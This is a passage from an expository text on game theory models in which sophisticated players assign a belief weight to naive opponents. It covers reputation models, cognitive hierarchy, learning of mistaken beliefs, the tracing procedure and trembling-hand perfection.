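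Levin and Zhang's version of the formula leaves some beliefs unrestricted because it multiplies both probabilities by the chance that the player's own strategy leads to the node. If A's strategy is to take at node 1, this chance is zero at node 3, and the formula doesn't restrict her belief there. They therefore add the assumption that she expects a sophisticated opponent always to take. Sequential equilibrium does restrict her belief at node 3, because she learns nothing about B from her own slip. Beliefs are also less restricted if λ is 0 or if there are moves that naive players never make.

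### The chain-store paradox

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson added players with fixed strategies to equilibrium models before Levin and Zhang did. They used these players in three 1982 papers to address two puzzles about backward induction.

Reinhard Selten described the first puzzle in 1978. A chain store has a monopoly in each of several towns, and in each town in turn a different competitor decides whether to enter. If the competitor stays out, it gets 0 and the chain store gets a, where a > 1. If the competitor enters, the chain store can share the market or start a price war. Sharing gives the competitor b, where 0 < b < 1, and the chain store 0. A price war gives the competitor b − 1 and the chain store −1.

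In the last town, the chain store has no later competitors to frighten off, so it shares. The competitor in the second-last town knows that the outcome in the last one is already settled, so a price war there would achieve nothing either. By backward induction, every competitor enters and the chain store never fights, even though it seems sensible to fight early competitors to frighten off later ones. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out how extreme this result is. Even if the chain store had fought every competitor so far, the next would still be certain that the chain store would share.

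With only one town, there is also a Nash equilibrium in which the competitor stays out because the chain store threatens to fight. The threat doesn't reduce the chain store's payoff, since the competitor never enters. But coin-tossing competitors would enter half the time, so planning to fight would lower a sophisticated chain store's average payoff by λ/2. This equilibrium therefore disappears for any λ above 0.

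Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added a small probability δ that the chain store is "strong", meaning it prefers a price war to sharing. A strong chain store always fights. An ordinary one, which they call weak, can also fight to keep competitors thinking it may be strong. If it ever shares, everyone knows it is weak, and all later competitors enter.

When n towns are left, including its own, the competitor stays out if it assigns a probability above bⁿ to the chain store being strong. For example, suppose b is 0.5 and δ is 0.1.

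1. With four or more towns left, bⁿ is at most 0.0625, which is below δ, so competitors stay out.
2. With three towns left, bⁿ is 0.125 and the competitor enters. A weak chain store fights with probability one third, so the overall chance of a fight is 0.4.
3. If the chain store does fight, the belief that it is strong rises from 0.1 to 0.25. The next competitor is then exactly indifferent and chooses at random whether to enter.

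If b is the same and δ is 0.001, competitors stay out whenever more than ten towns remain. The chain store's average profit per town therefore approaches a as the number of towns grows, for any δ above 0, but it is 0 if δ is 0.

Milgrom and Roberts obtain a similar result from a different kind of doubt. In their model, the competitors are not quite sure that the chain store chooses rationally. They assign a small probability to the store following a fixed rule of always fighting, and another small probability to it always sharing.

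Even a tiny initial belief that the chain store always fights can limit how many competitors enter. In one of their examples, competitors earn 1 from entering unopposed, 0 if the chain store fights, and at least 0.75 from staying out. They enter only if they think the chance of a fight is below a quarter, so each fight multiplies their belief in an always-fight rule by at least four. If that belief starts at one in a thousand, at most four competitors will enter against a chain store that always fights, however many towns there are. If it starts at one in a billion, at most fourteen will.

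A long horizon helps a chain store only if it cares enough about future profit. Kreps and Wilson show that a weak chain store gives in to the first competitor that enters if the store values profit in the next town at less than 1/(a + 1) of profit in the current one.

Kreps and Wilson also consider a single competitor that repeatedly decides whether to enter and may itself be strong. Both sides then have a reputation to protect, and each keeps up the price war hoping the other will give in first, which Kreps and Wilson compare to the game of chicken.

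### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the second puzzle, two people play the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. Defecting is best in the last round, so by backward induction both players defect in every round. In experiments, people often cooperate for some time and earn more than they would if both always defected.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, assume that one player, Column, believes there is a small probability δ that the other player, Row, is committed to tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies her opponent's previous move. As a numerical example, suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 1, mutual defection pays each 0, defecting alone pays 1.5, cooperating alone pays −1, and δ is 0.1.

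1. If Row ever departs from tit-for-tat, Column knows that she isn't committed to it. Backward induction then applies, and both get 0 from the remaining rounds.
2. Column can cooperate until Row first defects and then defect for ever. With n rounds left, this earns him at least 0.1n − 1 on average, as long as he cooperated in the previous round.
3. By copying tit-for-tat, an uncommitted Row always ends up within 2.5 of whatever Column earns.
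4. So Row's payoff from copying tit-for-tat grows with the number of rounds left, while departing from it earns her at most 1.5. Copying is certain to be better when more than 72 rounds remain.

In a game of 1,000 rounds, Row therefore plays tit-for-tat for at least the first 928. Column may sometimes defect, but this lowers his payoff, so the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on δ and not on the length of the game. Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose and that actual departures from cooperation should come much later.

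Kreps and colleagues show that cooperation survives even if Column knows that Row isn't committed to tit-for-tat, as long as Row isn't sure that he knows. She keeps playing tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling him, and he plays along because he gains from it too. Backward induction needs the absence of committed players to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

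A small doubt about the number of rounds can have a similar effect. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible if this number is almost, but not quite, common knowledge.

### How do these models differ from NLK?

In all of these models, a sophisticated player can imitate a player with a fixed strategy. Levin and Zhang see three main differences between these models and their own.

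The 1982 papers deliberately make the probability of a committed player tiny. If it were large, cooperating or fighting might be sensible even in a single round, and there would be no puzzle. In NLK, λ is usually large, though the values that best fit centipede experiments range from 0 to 0.5. The two approaches don't differ mathematically here, since a λ of a few per cent is enough to make A pass at the start of the six-node centipede.

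Levin and Zhang use the same naive player, a coin-tosser, in every game, while the 1982 papers choose a committed type to suit each game. This difference matters more than the size of the belief weight, because a coin-tosser can't replace the committed types in either puzzle.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-tosser ignores earlier rounds, so nobody can gain by cooperating with him. In the last round, a sophisticated player defects whatever she believes. In the round before, her choice cannot affect what anyone does next, so she defects again, and so on back to the first round. NLK with coin-tossing naive players therefore predicts that sophisticated players always defect, even if λ is 0.99. In the chain-store game, if b is above 0.5, competitors gain on average from entering even against a chain store that is certain to toss coins, so they always enter, and a sophisticated chain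 store never fights.

The coin-tosser can sustain passing in the centipede game because a player needs only a one-in-seven chance that the other will pass to make passing worthwhile. A type tailored to the game would lower the λ required. If naive players always passed, A would pass at the first node for any λ above 1/343, instead of 8/343.

Kreps, Wilson and their co-authors wanted to show that fighting and cooperation are compatible with standard equilibrium analysis once we drop an unrealistic assumption about what everyone knows. The small doubt in the 1982 models usually describes the situation correctly, as λ does in NLK when it equals ρ. Levin and Zhang, in contrast, want to describe people whose beliefs about others may be wrong.

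### Can a tailored type explain anything?

An analyst who can choose the committed type may also be able to choose the result. Kreps and Wilson themselves suspected that a clever choice of the small uncertainty could produce "whatever one wishes", and they saw nothing in game theory to guide the choice. They had no proof, but *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves a result of this kind for doubt about the number of rounds. With a suitable small doubt, a repeated game has a Nash equilibrium close to any feasible single-round outcome in which each player gets at least what they could secure alone.

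Bayes' rule also doesn't determine what players believe at points that are never reached, so more equilibria are possible. Kreps and Wilson give an example with two towns in which even a strong chain store shares the market in the first town, because the second competitor would take a fight there as a sign of weakness. Bayes' rule allows this belief because nobody ever fights in the first town. Kreps and Wilson exclude the example by requiring that fighting never makes a chain store look weaker.

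Milgrom and Roberts reply that some doubts are more reasonable than others. A competitor might suspect that the chain store has committed itself to fighting, that it is playing a larger game, or that its managers don't decide as a single rational person would. When several committed types seem possible, they suggest keeping those that are consistent with the play that results from including them. The always-fight rule does well on this test, since a weak chain store also fights until near the end. So does tit-for-tat, which Row follows for most of the game.

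This test narrows the choice but is unlikely to leave a single type, and Milgrom and Roberts only proposed it as a subject for later work. The models themselves also limit the choice, because not every small doubt produces the desired result. For example, Kreps and colleagues show that if Column suspects that Row enjoys mutual cooperation, while everyone knows that Column doesn't, both players still defect in every round.

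Levin and Zhang give a stronger answer to the objection by fixing the naive strategy in advance for all games, but the model then can't explain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Experimenters can instead influence what players believe about their opponents and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) reports experiments that varied participants' ability to build a reputation and their belief that the opponent was irrational or altruistic. The participants' responses strongly supported the reputation model's prediction.

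## Is the weight a fact about the population or a belief?

An experimenter who hints that some opponents may be irrational changes what people believe without changing who they play against. The NLK definition includes the belief, λ, but not the actual share of naive players, ρ, so anyone who applies it still has to decide what λ describes. Levin and Zhang give two interpretations. In one, sophisticated players face a population that includes naive players, and their estimate of the naive share may be right or wrong. In the other, players have different levels of sophistication, and each is unsure whether her opponent is at her own level or the one below.

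### A correct belief

When λ equals ρ, an NLK equilibrium is an ordinary Bayesian equilibrium. Nature makes each player naive with probability ρ, everyone knows ρ, and each player learns only her own type. Naive players fit the standard framework if we give them the same payoff whatever happens, because every choice is then a best response, including choosing at random. The players have a common prior, meaning they start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have learned since.

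The correct λ is the share of naive players among the opponents that sophisticated players meet, which can differ from the share in the whole population. If half the population is naive but sophisticated players play 70 per cent of their games against one another, as members of a chess club might, their correct λ is 0.3.

Under a common draw, a positive λ can be correct only if a sophisticated player sometimes faces only naive players, as in the existence proof for games where players move in turn.

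*Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2003) treats the weight as a fact about the population. It models wartime deception, like the Allies' feint at Calais before they attacked Normandy on D-Day. Some senders and receivers of messages are "mortal" and follow simple rules, such as believing whatever they hear. The rest are fully rational and know how common mortals are. If enough receivers are credulous, a rational sender lies. Rational receivers expect the lie and aren't fooled, but there are too few of them to make lying unprofitable.

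Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players' Models of Other Players*, tested whether people playing a game for the first time have beliefs this accurate. Their experiment used symmetric games that gave each player three strategies. They proposed five types of player with limited rationality, who differed in their beliefs about the other players and in how well they could best-respond to those beliefs. They also allowed for a "rational expectations" type, who best-responds to what the others actually do. Levin and Zhang report that the results reject the existence of this type.

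That counts against λ = ρ as a description of newcomers, though perhaps not decisively. A player with rational expectations has to predict the whole distribution of choices in every game, and someone could fail to do that and still have a fairly good idea of how many opponents are naive.

### A wrong belief

Suppose that 80 per cent of a large population toss coins in chicken, so ρ is 0.8, but sophisticated players have a λ of 0.5. In the mixed equilibrium, sophisticated players choose Dove one time in six. If they were right about the population, Dove and Hawk would earn the same on average. But the population actually chooses Dove about 43 per cent of the time (0.8 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/6), so Hawk earns 30.3 on average and Dove earns 24.3.

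The mistake lowers sophisticated players' payoffs only slightly. They already choose Hawk five times out of six, which earns them 29.3 on average, and any one of them would gain only 1 by always choosing Hawk.

If all the sophisticated players corrected their belief, they would be worse off. With a λ of 0.8, which is above the threshold of two thirds, every sophisticated player always chooses Hawk. The population then chooses Dove 40 per cent of the time, and a sophisticated player earns 28. Each would prefer to be the only one to learn the truth, because once they all know it, any two who meet both choose Hawk.

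### What feedback would correct it?

A player who sees her opponents' choices can discover that her prediction of their play is wrong. She expects Dove a third of the time and sees it 43 per cent of the time, although she needs about 90 games before a gap of that size exceeds two standard errors. She can learn the same thing from her own payoffs, since each of the four payoffs in chicken identifies the opponent's choice.

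She may not need to think about her belief at all. Crawford and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, where people repeat actions that have earned high payoffs, players need not even know they are in a game. Hawk's average payoff is 6 higher than Dove's, so a reinforcement learner would gradually play Hawk more often.

She will find it harder to learn why Dove is so common. There may be more naive players than she thought, or λ may be 0.5 with either naive players choosing Dove 70 per cent of the time or sophisticated players choosing it 37 per cent of the time. All three explanations produce the same frequency. Which one is right makes no difference to her next game of chicken, but it matters if she plays a different game with the same people, because the share of naive players carries over and a tendency to choose Dove may not.

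Her choice can also become correct before her belief does. Once λ passes two thirds, she always plays Hawk, and a further rise to the true value of 0.8 wouldn't change her behaviour or her earnings. To learn ρ, she would have to identify the naive players, perhaps by watching the same people in many games or hearing them explain their choices.

Some mistaken beliefs about how many players are naive survive any amount of experience. In the used-car example, naive and sophisticated sellers each agree to sell half the time, although only naive sellers ever sell a good car. A buyer who sees only whether sellers agree therefore learns nothing about how many are naive.

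Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the buyer's λ is 0.5. She thinks that a car whose seller agrees to sell is worth $750 to her on average, so she never buys at the price of $1,000. These cars are actually worth $1,350 to her on average, but she never finds out because she never buys one. If ρ is instead 0.5 and λ is 0.9, she buys, expecting 45 per cent of her cars to be good, and discovers her error when only 25 per cent are.

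Levin and Zhang suggest that experience could lead players to a "full-equilibrium" in which λ and ρ are both 0. This would require two kinds of learning. Sophisticated players would have to correct their beliefs for λ to approach ρ, and naive players would have to stop being naive for ρ to reach 0. The NLK model does not include the second kind of learning, because naive play is fixed.

*Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2000) replaces naive players with adaptive learners, who respond to their own experience and ignore other people's payoffs. ("EWA" stands for experience-weighted attraction, a rule for how past payoffs affect later choices.) Sophisticated players forecast what everyone will do and best-respond. The model has separate parameters for the actual share of sophisticated players and the share they perceive, like ρ and λ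 in NLK.

Adaptive players learn, unlike players who choose by tossing a coin, so a farsighted sophisticated player can also teach them by accepting a lower payoff now to influence their later choices. The model described behaviour in guessing games and repeated trust games better than one with only adaptive learners. With teaching included, it also predicted better than a version of the older reputation models that allows for players' errors.

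A mistaken first impression can have lasting effects even if people soon correct it. Crawford and colleagues note that when a game has several equilibria, the one that players eventually learn may depend on how they first responded. Two people who play chicken repeatedly might settle into one always playing Hawk and the other Dove, with their early choices determining who plays which.

### Which way are people likely to be wrong?

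The false consensus effect, which Lee Ross and colleagues described in 1977, would make λ less than ρ. As evidence for the effect, Levin and Zhang cite Brian Mullen and colleagues' 1985 review of 115 tests. Levin and Zhang also write "λ < ρ" for the two studies that found the opposite bias, but this should be λ > ρ.

Seeing oneself as typical isn't necessarily a bias. Suppose a sophisticated player starts out thinking that every possible share of sophisticated players in the population is equally likely, and her only evidence is that she is sophisticated herself. Bayes' rule then gives an expected share of two thirds, so her λ should be one third. If half the population is naive, her λ is too low even though her reasoning is correct.

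We expect this gap to close as she learns about other people. Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel reported in 2000 that the false consensus effect disappears when people get representative information about others and have money at stake. In the first round of many game experiments, players have money at stake but no information about the other players.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect. A player who overrates her skill relative to others will probably think that too many of them are naive, which puts λ above ρ. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) gives evidence of overconfidence as one reason to study players who underestimate their opponents. Overconfidence isn't universal either. *Inclusive Cognitive Hierarchy* (Koriyama and Ozkes, 2020) cites a study in which students who had received no feedback underestimated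 their own grades. When Levin and Zhang fitted λ and ρ freely to one experiment, λ came out well above ρ, which fits overconfidence better than false consensus.

Once there are more than two kinds of player, both biases can occur together. In Koriyama and Ozkes's model, players at each level know the true relative sizes of the groups up to and including their own, but think that nobody is above them. If f(h) is the true share at level h, a level-k player believes that the share is

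$$g_k(h)=\frac{f(h)}{f(0)+f(1)+\dots+f(k)}.$$

The only change from the cognitive hierarchy model is that the sum includes f(k), the share of players at the player's own level. The table shows the resulting beliefs if levels follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1.5, so 22 per cent of players are really at level 0.

| Player's level | Share she believes is at level 0 | Share she believes is at her own level | True share at her own level |
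|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 33% |
| 2 | 28% | 31% | 25% |
| 3 | 24% | 13% | 13% |

A level-1 player overestimates both how many people are like her and how many are naive, because she leaves out higher-level players and divides their share between the two groups she knows about. False consensus therefore implies a λ below ρ only if everyone is either naive or of a single sophisticated type. With just those two groups, Koriyama and Ozkes's formula gives λ = ρ.

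### A weight on every rung

Levin and Zhang's second interpretation adds higher types to the model. Type 0 is naive, and type 1 is the sophisticated player of the basic model. A player of any type m above 0 believes that each opponent is of type m − 1 with probability λ and of her own type with probability 1 − λ. If λ is 1, type m is the level-m player of the level-k model. If λ is 0, every type above 0 plays a Nash equilibrium.

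In chicken, suppose that all players of the same type use the same strategy, and let pₘ be the probability that type m chooses Dove. A type-m player is indifferent when her overall chance of meeting a Dove is one third, so if she mixes,

$$p_m=\frac{\tfrac13-\lambda\,p_{m-1}}{1-\lambda},\qquad\text{or}\qquad p_m-\tfrac13=-\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\left(p_{m-1}-\tfrac13\right).$$

Each type overcorrects or undercorrects for the one below, depending on the size of λ/(1 − λ).

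| λ | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Above 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When λ is below one half, higher types approach the Nash probability of one third. At one half, they keep alternating between one sixth and one half. Above one half, the swings grow until they reach the limits, and above two thirds the choices are the same as in the level-k model. So higher types approach Nash equilibrium in chicken only if they believe that most opponents are at their own level.

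In this version, λ can't be a share of the population for every type of player at once, because a type-1 player believes that nobody is type 2 and a type-2 player believes that nobody is naive. If all three types exist, both are wrong. λ is better understood as a player's doubt about whether her opponent has reasoned as far as she has. Levin and Zhang's tests use only type 1, for which the two interpretations give the same predictions.

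Koriyama and Ozkes avoid the contradiction between types by letting each player believe that others may be at any level below hers, in proportion to each level's true share of the population. They also show why it matters that she allows for others at her own level. In a game where each of n players picks a number and loses the square of the group's total, a player's best response is minus the sum of the others' numbers, and everyone picks 0 in the symmetric Nash equilibrium.

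Suppose level-0 players pick 1. A level-1 player who expects only level-0 opponents picks −(n − 1), which is −2 in a group of three and −100 in a group of 101. If she gives probability g to each opponent being at level 0 and expects the rest to choose as she does, she picks

$$x=-\frac{(n-1)\,g}{1+(n-1)(1-g)}.$$

When g is 0.4, her number is −0.36 in a group of three and −0.66 in a group of 101. She holds back because she expects others like her to correct for the naive players too. As the group grows, her number approaches −g/(1 − g), or −0.67, instead of growing without limit. Koriyama and Ozkes prove a general version of this contrast for games in which the best response to others becomes ever steeper as the group grows. In games without that property, choices stay bounded whether or not players allow for others at their own level.

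### Beliefs about skill

Rogers and colleagues compare correct and mistaken beliefs in a model where sophistication is a matter of degree. They start from quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best. Each player has a skill level, which is how strongly her choices respond to payoffs. A player with no skill chooses uniformly at random, and a player's choices approach a perfect best response as her skill grows without limit. If those two extremes are the only types, the result is NLK with uniform naive play and independent draws.

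In one version of their model, everybody knows the true distribution of skill. In the other, a player can't imagine anyone whose skill exceeds some limit, and the limit is higher for more skilled players. She is right about the relative sizes of the groups below that limit. If F(x) is the true share of people with skill below x, a player whose limit is θ believes this share is F(x)/F(θ) for any x up to θ. Someone who can imagine only the less skilled half therefore thinks every group in that half is twice as large as it is.

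Rogers and colleagues give a reason besides overconfidence to expect such limits. A player who could work out what more skilled players would do would usually want to do the same, so she wouldn't stay at her own level. Thinking about more types also takes effort, and the benefit may be small. An earlier model by Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber instead assumes an extreme form of false consensus, in which players differ in skill but each believes that everyone else is exactly like her.

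In their experiments, Rogers and colleagues found significant evidence that players differ in skill, and that players underestimate others in at least some of the games. In most games, however, the versions with correct and mistaken beliefs fitted the data about equally well. We often can't tell from choices alone whether λ equals ρ, even in an experiment designed to test this.

### What must sophisticated players believe about each other's weight?

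A sophisticated player with a λ of 0.5 in chicken still needs to know how her sophisticated opponents will play, which depends on the opponents' own λ and on what they think hers is. The NLK definition resolves this by assuming that everyone has the same λ and that sophisticated players predict one another's strategies correctly.

If we drop that assumption, the same λ can lead to any choice. Suppose she thinks that half her opponents toss coins. Those opponents alone give her a 25 per cent chance of meeting a Dove.

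- If she thinks that sophisticated opponents have a λ of 0.8, she expects them to play Hawk. Her overall chance of meeting a Dove stays at 25 per cent, so she plays Dove.
- If she thinks that they have a λ of 0.5 and know that she does too, she expects them to play Dove one time in six. She is indifferent and can do the same.
- If she thinks that they have a λ of 0 and play the mixed Nash equilibrium, her chance of meeting a Dove rises to about 42 per cent, so she plays Hawk.

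The last case resembles the "worldly" type in Stahl and Wilson's model. Koriyama and Ozkes describe worldly players as believing that the population contains level-0, level-1 and equilibrium players. They stress that although a worldly player thinks others may be highly rational, she doesn't consider that they may be as worldly as she is.

Strangers probably don't all have the same λ. After Koriyama and Ozkes's voting experiment, 96 per cent of participants reported that they had at least sometimes allowed for others reasoning as they did. When asked what percentage of the others had used the same reasoning, their answers varied widely, and most were far from 0. Nobody was paid for accuracy, so these answers are only rough evidence, but they suggest that people differ in λ and that few have a λ of exactly 1.

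How much this matters depends on λ. If λ is above the game's uniqueness bound, which is two thirds in chicken, a sophisticated player's best choice is the same whatever other sophisticated players do, so she doesn't need to know their λ or even that they are rational. She usually does need this information when λ is below the bound.

Equilibrium in general raises the same question about knowledge. According to *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, the standard approach assumes that players best-respond, believe that others do, and so on without end. NLK restricts this assumption to sophisticated players, who hold these beliefs about one another but not about every player they might meet.

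Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, ask how much players must know about each other's rationality to play an equilibrium in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They start from the old puzzle of why a player would choose an equilibrium strategy instead of trying to exploit an opponent who may be naive. They replace knowledge of the opponent's rationality with two conditions on which actions are plausible. First, all of a player's plausible actions must be best responses to a single belief about the opponent. Second, plausible actions must remain plausible when we remove the implausible ones from the game. In almost all two-player zero-sum games, the only actions that meet both conditions are those used in the unique Nash equilibrium.

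A sophisticated player can break the second condition. Suppose she can play safe or set a trap, and her opponent can play sensibly or blunder. He loses whatever she wins.

| | Sensible | Blunder |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 2 |
| **Trap** | 0 | 10 |

Blundering is always worse for him, so in Nash equilibrium he plays sensibly and she plays safe. If naive opponents choose by tossing a coin, playing safe is worth 1 + 0.5λ to her and setting the trap is worth 5λ, so she sets the trap when λ is above 2/9. She would never set it if we discarded the blunder as implausible, but she doesn't discard the blunder, because a naive opponent could still make it.

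The conflict disappears if we apply Brandl and Brandt's conditions to the transformed game, where the chance of a blunder is already part of a player's payoffs. The naive players add a bonus to her payoff from each strategy. Subtracting that bonus from her opponent's payoffs doesn't affect his incentives, because he can't influence it, and we can do the same with his bonus. The transformed version of a zero-sum game is therefore equivalent to a zero-sum game. So in almost all such games, for any λ below 1, the two conditions lead sophisticated players to the actions of their NLK equilibrium without assuming that they know each other to be rational. They still have to know each other's λ to know which transformed game they are playing.

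In chicken, even that isn't enough, because when λ is below two thirds the transformed game has three equilibria, and all three pass Brandl and Brandt's test. Brandl and Brandt regard the choice among several equilibria as a matter of convention.

### Is it still an equilibrium if the belief is wrong?

Rogers and colleagues argue that a model like this describes an equilibrium in the same sense as a Bayesian equilibrium, whose standard definition doesn't require players to have a common prior. The players in their model all know how each type behaves and disagree only about how common the types are.

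The basic NLK model departs less from the usual assumptions than theirs. With two players, or with independent draws, sophisticated players who all have the same λ have a common prior. They agree that Nature makes each player naive with probability λ, and they best-respond to one another on that basis. Their shared prior is wrong when λ differs from ρ.

However, a player who misjudges ρ is wrong about what her opponent is likely to do, and Crawford and colleagues count correct beliefs as part of equilibrium. Levin and Zhang agree, so they reserve the term "full-equilibrium" for the case where λ equals ρ.

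A more practical objection is that, in the example with ρ = 0.8, each sophisticated player knows that other sophisticated players choose Dove one time in six, but doesn't know that people in general choose it 43 per cent of the time. The second fact is much easier to observe, so if she had learned the first from experience, she would have noticed the second too.

So she must have worked out the one-in-six figure from a λ that she knows the others share. Sophisticated players might share a mistaken λ if an experimenter announced it, or if they all held the same stereotype about another group, as science students might about humanities students. Otherwise, it is hard to see how they would agree on a wrong number.

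The objection is weakest when λ is above the uniqueness bound, because players then don't need to agree, and in cases like the used-car example, where nothing the buyer sees contradicts her belief. In chicken with a λ of 0.5 and a ρ of 0.8, the equilibrium at best describes the first few dozen games.

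## What does the weight mean when the analyst chooses it?

An NLK player's belief about her opponents can be true or false. Other parts of game theory mix a fixed strategy with equilibrium play in the same way, but there a theorist or programmer sets the weight, and no player has to believe it. For example, the weight can mark a step in a calculation or limit how much a poker program can lose.

### Tracing a path to an equilibrium

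When a game has several Nash equilibria, the definition gives no reason to expect one of them rather than another. In 1975, Harsanyi proposed a way to choose. All the players start from the same prior, p, which gives a probability for each player's strategies and which everyone can work out from the game itself. For any number t from 0 to 1, player i's payoff is then

$$t\,u_i(s)+(1-t)\,u_i(s_i,p_{-i}).$$

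This is the transformed game, with t = 1 − λ and the prior in place of the naive strategy. With three or more players, it corresponds to a common draw because the resulting belief can be correlated across opponents (Herings and van den Elzen, 1998, *Computation of the Nash Equilibrium Selected by the Tracing Procedure*).

The tracing procedure starts with λ at 1, where everyone best-responds to the prior. The theorist then lowers λ to 0, following the equilibrium as it changes, and the procedure selects the equilibrium she reaches. Herings and van den Elzen interpret this as players realising that the others won't follow the prior, and giving it less and less weight. Harsanyi (1987), in *The tracing procedure*, calls it a "self-correcting reasoning procedure". The players do all this reasoning before anyone moves, so a λ of 0.6 is a stage of reasoning and not an estimate of how many people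 are naive.

*Robust Equilibria under Linear Tracing Procedure* (Liu, 2011) traces a path in a coordination game. Two players each choose Low or High. They get 1 each if both choose Low, 3 each if both choose High, and nothing if they differ. Both matching pairs are equilibria, and in a third equilibrium each player chooses Low with probability 0.75. In Liu's prior, player 1 chooses Low with probability 0.5 and player 2 with probability 0.8.

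1. When λ is 1, player 1 expects 0.8 from Low and 0.6 from High, so she chooses Low. Player 2 expects 0.5 from Low and 1.5 from High, so he chooses High. They fail to match.
2. As λ falls, each gives more weight to the other's current choice. Against High, player 1 expects 0.8λ from Low and 0.6λ + 3(1 − λ) from High. These are equal when λ is 15/16. Player 2 would not switch to Low until λ reached 0.5.
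3. Player 1 therefore switches first. From then on both choose High, and they still do when λ reaches 0.

The other two equilibria lie on a separate path, so the theorist never finds them if she starts from this prior. Both players choosing Low is an equilibrium for λ up to 0.5, where it meets the mixed equilibrium, and neither exists at higher weights.

The analyst might find other equilibria by starting from a different prior. If the prior gives each player a probability above 0.75 of choosing Low, both start at Low and stay there. If we picked the two probabilities at random, the path would end with both choosing High eleven times out of twelve. Harsanyi acknowledges that the solution depends heavily on the prior.

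### Why does the path reach the other end?

An equilibrium exists at every λ, but this doesn't guarantee that a connected set of equilibria runs from λ = 0 to λ = 1. A theorem that Felix Browder proved in 1960 provides that guarantee. Suppose a continuous function takes a number λ between 0 and 1 and a point s in a closed, bounded and convex set, and returns a point in the same set. The fixed points are the pairs (λ, s) for which the function returns s. They include a connected set that touches both λ = 0 and λ = 1, as stated in *Homotopy Methods to Compute Equilibria in Game Theory* (Herings and Peeters, 2006).

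Levy (2023), in *Slicing the Nash equilibrium manifold*, proves this by contradiction. If no connected set of equilibria spanned the parameter's whole range, we could deform the set of equilibria until some value of the parameter had no equilibrium, which is impossible.

A player can have many best responses, so the best-response rule isn't a function. Andreu Mas-Colell extended Browder's theorem to rules that satisfy Kakutani's conditions, and the best-response rule of the transformed game satisfies them. The first proof in *Two simple proofs of the feasibility of the linear tracing procedure* (Herings, 2000) uses an extension of this kind.

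The second proof avoids sets of best responses. One way to do this is with a function from Nash's own work. Given any profile, the function raises the probability of each strategy that would do better than the player's current mixture, in proportion to the gain, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. It is continuous and leaves a profile unchanged exactly when the profile is an equilibrium. Herings (2000) also shows that the convergence of several other adjustment processes in game theory and economics rests on Browder's theorem.

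Polynomial equations and inequalities define the equilibria of a finite game. Herings and van den Elzen explain that a connected set defined this way always contains a path from one end to the other, although connected sets in general need not.

The path may double back, as it does in the game with Steady, Trap and Blunder when the prior is uniform. Both players choose Trap when λ is 1, and this stops being an equilibrium when λ falls below 0.375. To stay on the path, the theorist then has to *raise* λ to about 0.545 while the players gradually shift from Trap to Steady. She can lower it to 0 only after that. It is hard to see this as players giving the prior less and less weight. If λ were a real belief that fell with experience, play would have to jump from Trap to Steady at 0.375.

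The path can also split. In chicken with a coin-tossing prior, both players choose Hawk until λ falls to two thirds, where the path splits into three branches, one for each Nash equilibrium. The procedure therefore doesn't select an equilibrium. A small change in the prior breaks the tie. If the column player is slightly more likely than the row player to choose Dove in the prior, the column player switches to Dove first, and the path ends with the row player choosing Hawk.

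Harsanyi proved that such ties are rare and that the procedure gives a single answer in almost all cases. A second version, which adds a term based on the logarithms of the players' probabilities, always gives a single answer. In chicken with the coin-tossing prior, that answer must be the mixed equilibrium, because the procedure treats the two players alike.

*The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (2010) proves that finding the equilibrium at the end of the path is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe that its hardest problems are harder than those in PPAD, the class that covers the search for *any* Nash equilibrium. Finding the equilibrium at the end of a particular path therefore seems much harder than finding any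 equilibrium.

A program can follow the path exactly when there are two players. With three or more, the equations are no longer linear, so Herings and van den Elzen divide the space of weights and strategies into small pieces and follow an approximate path through them.

### Trembling hands

In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, Selten (1975) also lets the weight shrink to zero, but does so to test equilibria the theorist already has. In a perturbed version of the game, each player plays every strategy with at least some small probability, as if her hand might slip. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria of perturbed games as these minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

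This is NLK with independent draws and a naive strategy that gives every option a positive probability. To see why, set the minimum probability of each strategy to λ times its probability under σ⁰. The mixed strategies that player j can still choose are exactly those of the form

$$x_j=\lambda\sigma_j^0+(1-\lambda)\sigma_j,$$

where σⱼ can be any mixed strategy. Player i's payoff in the perturbed game is

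$$u_i(x_i,x_{-i})=\lambda\,u_i(\sigma_i^0,x_{-i})+(1-\lambda)\,u_i(\sigma_i,x_{-i}).$$

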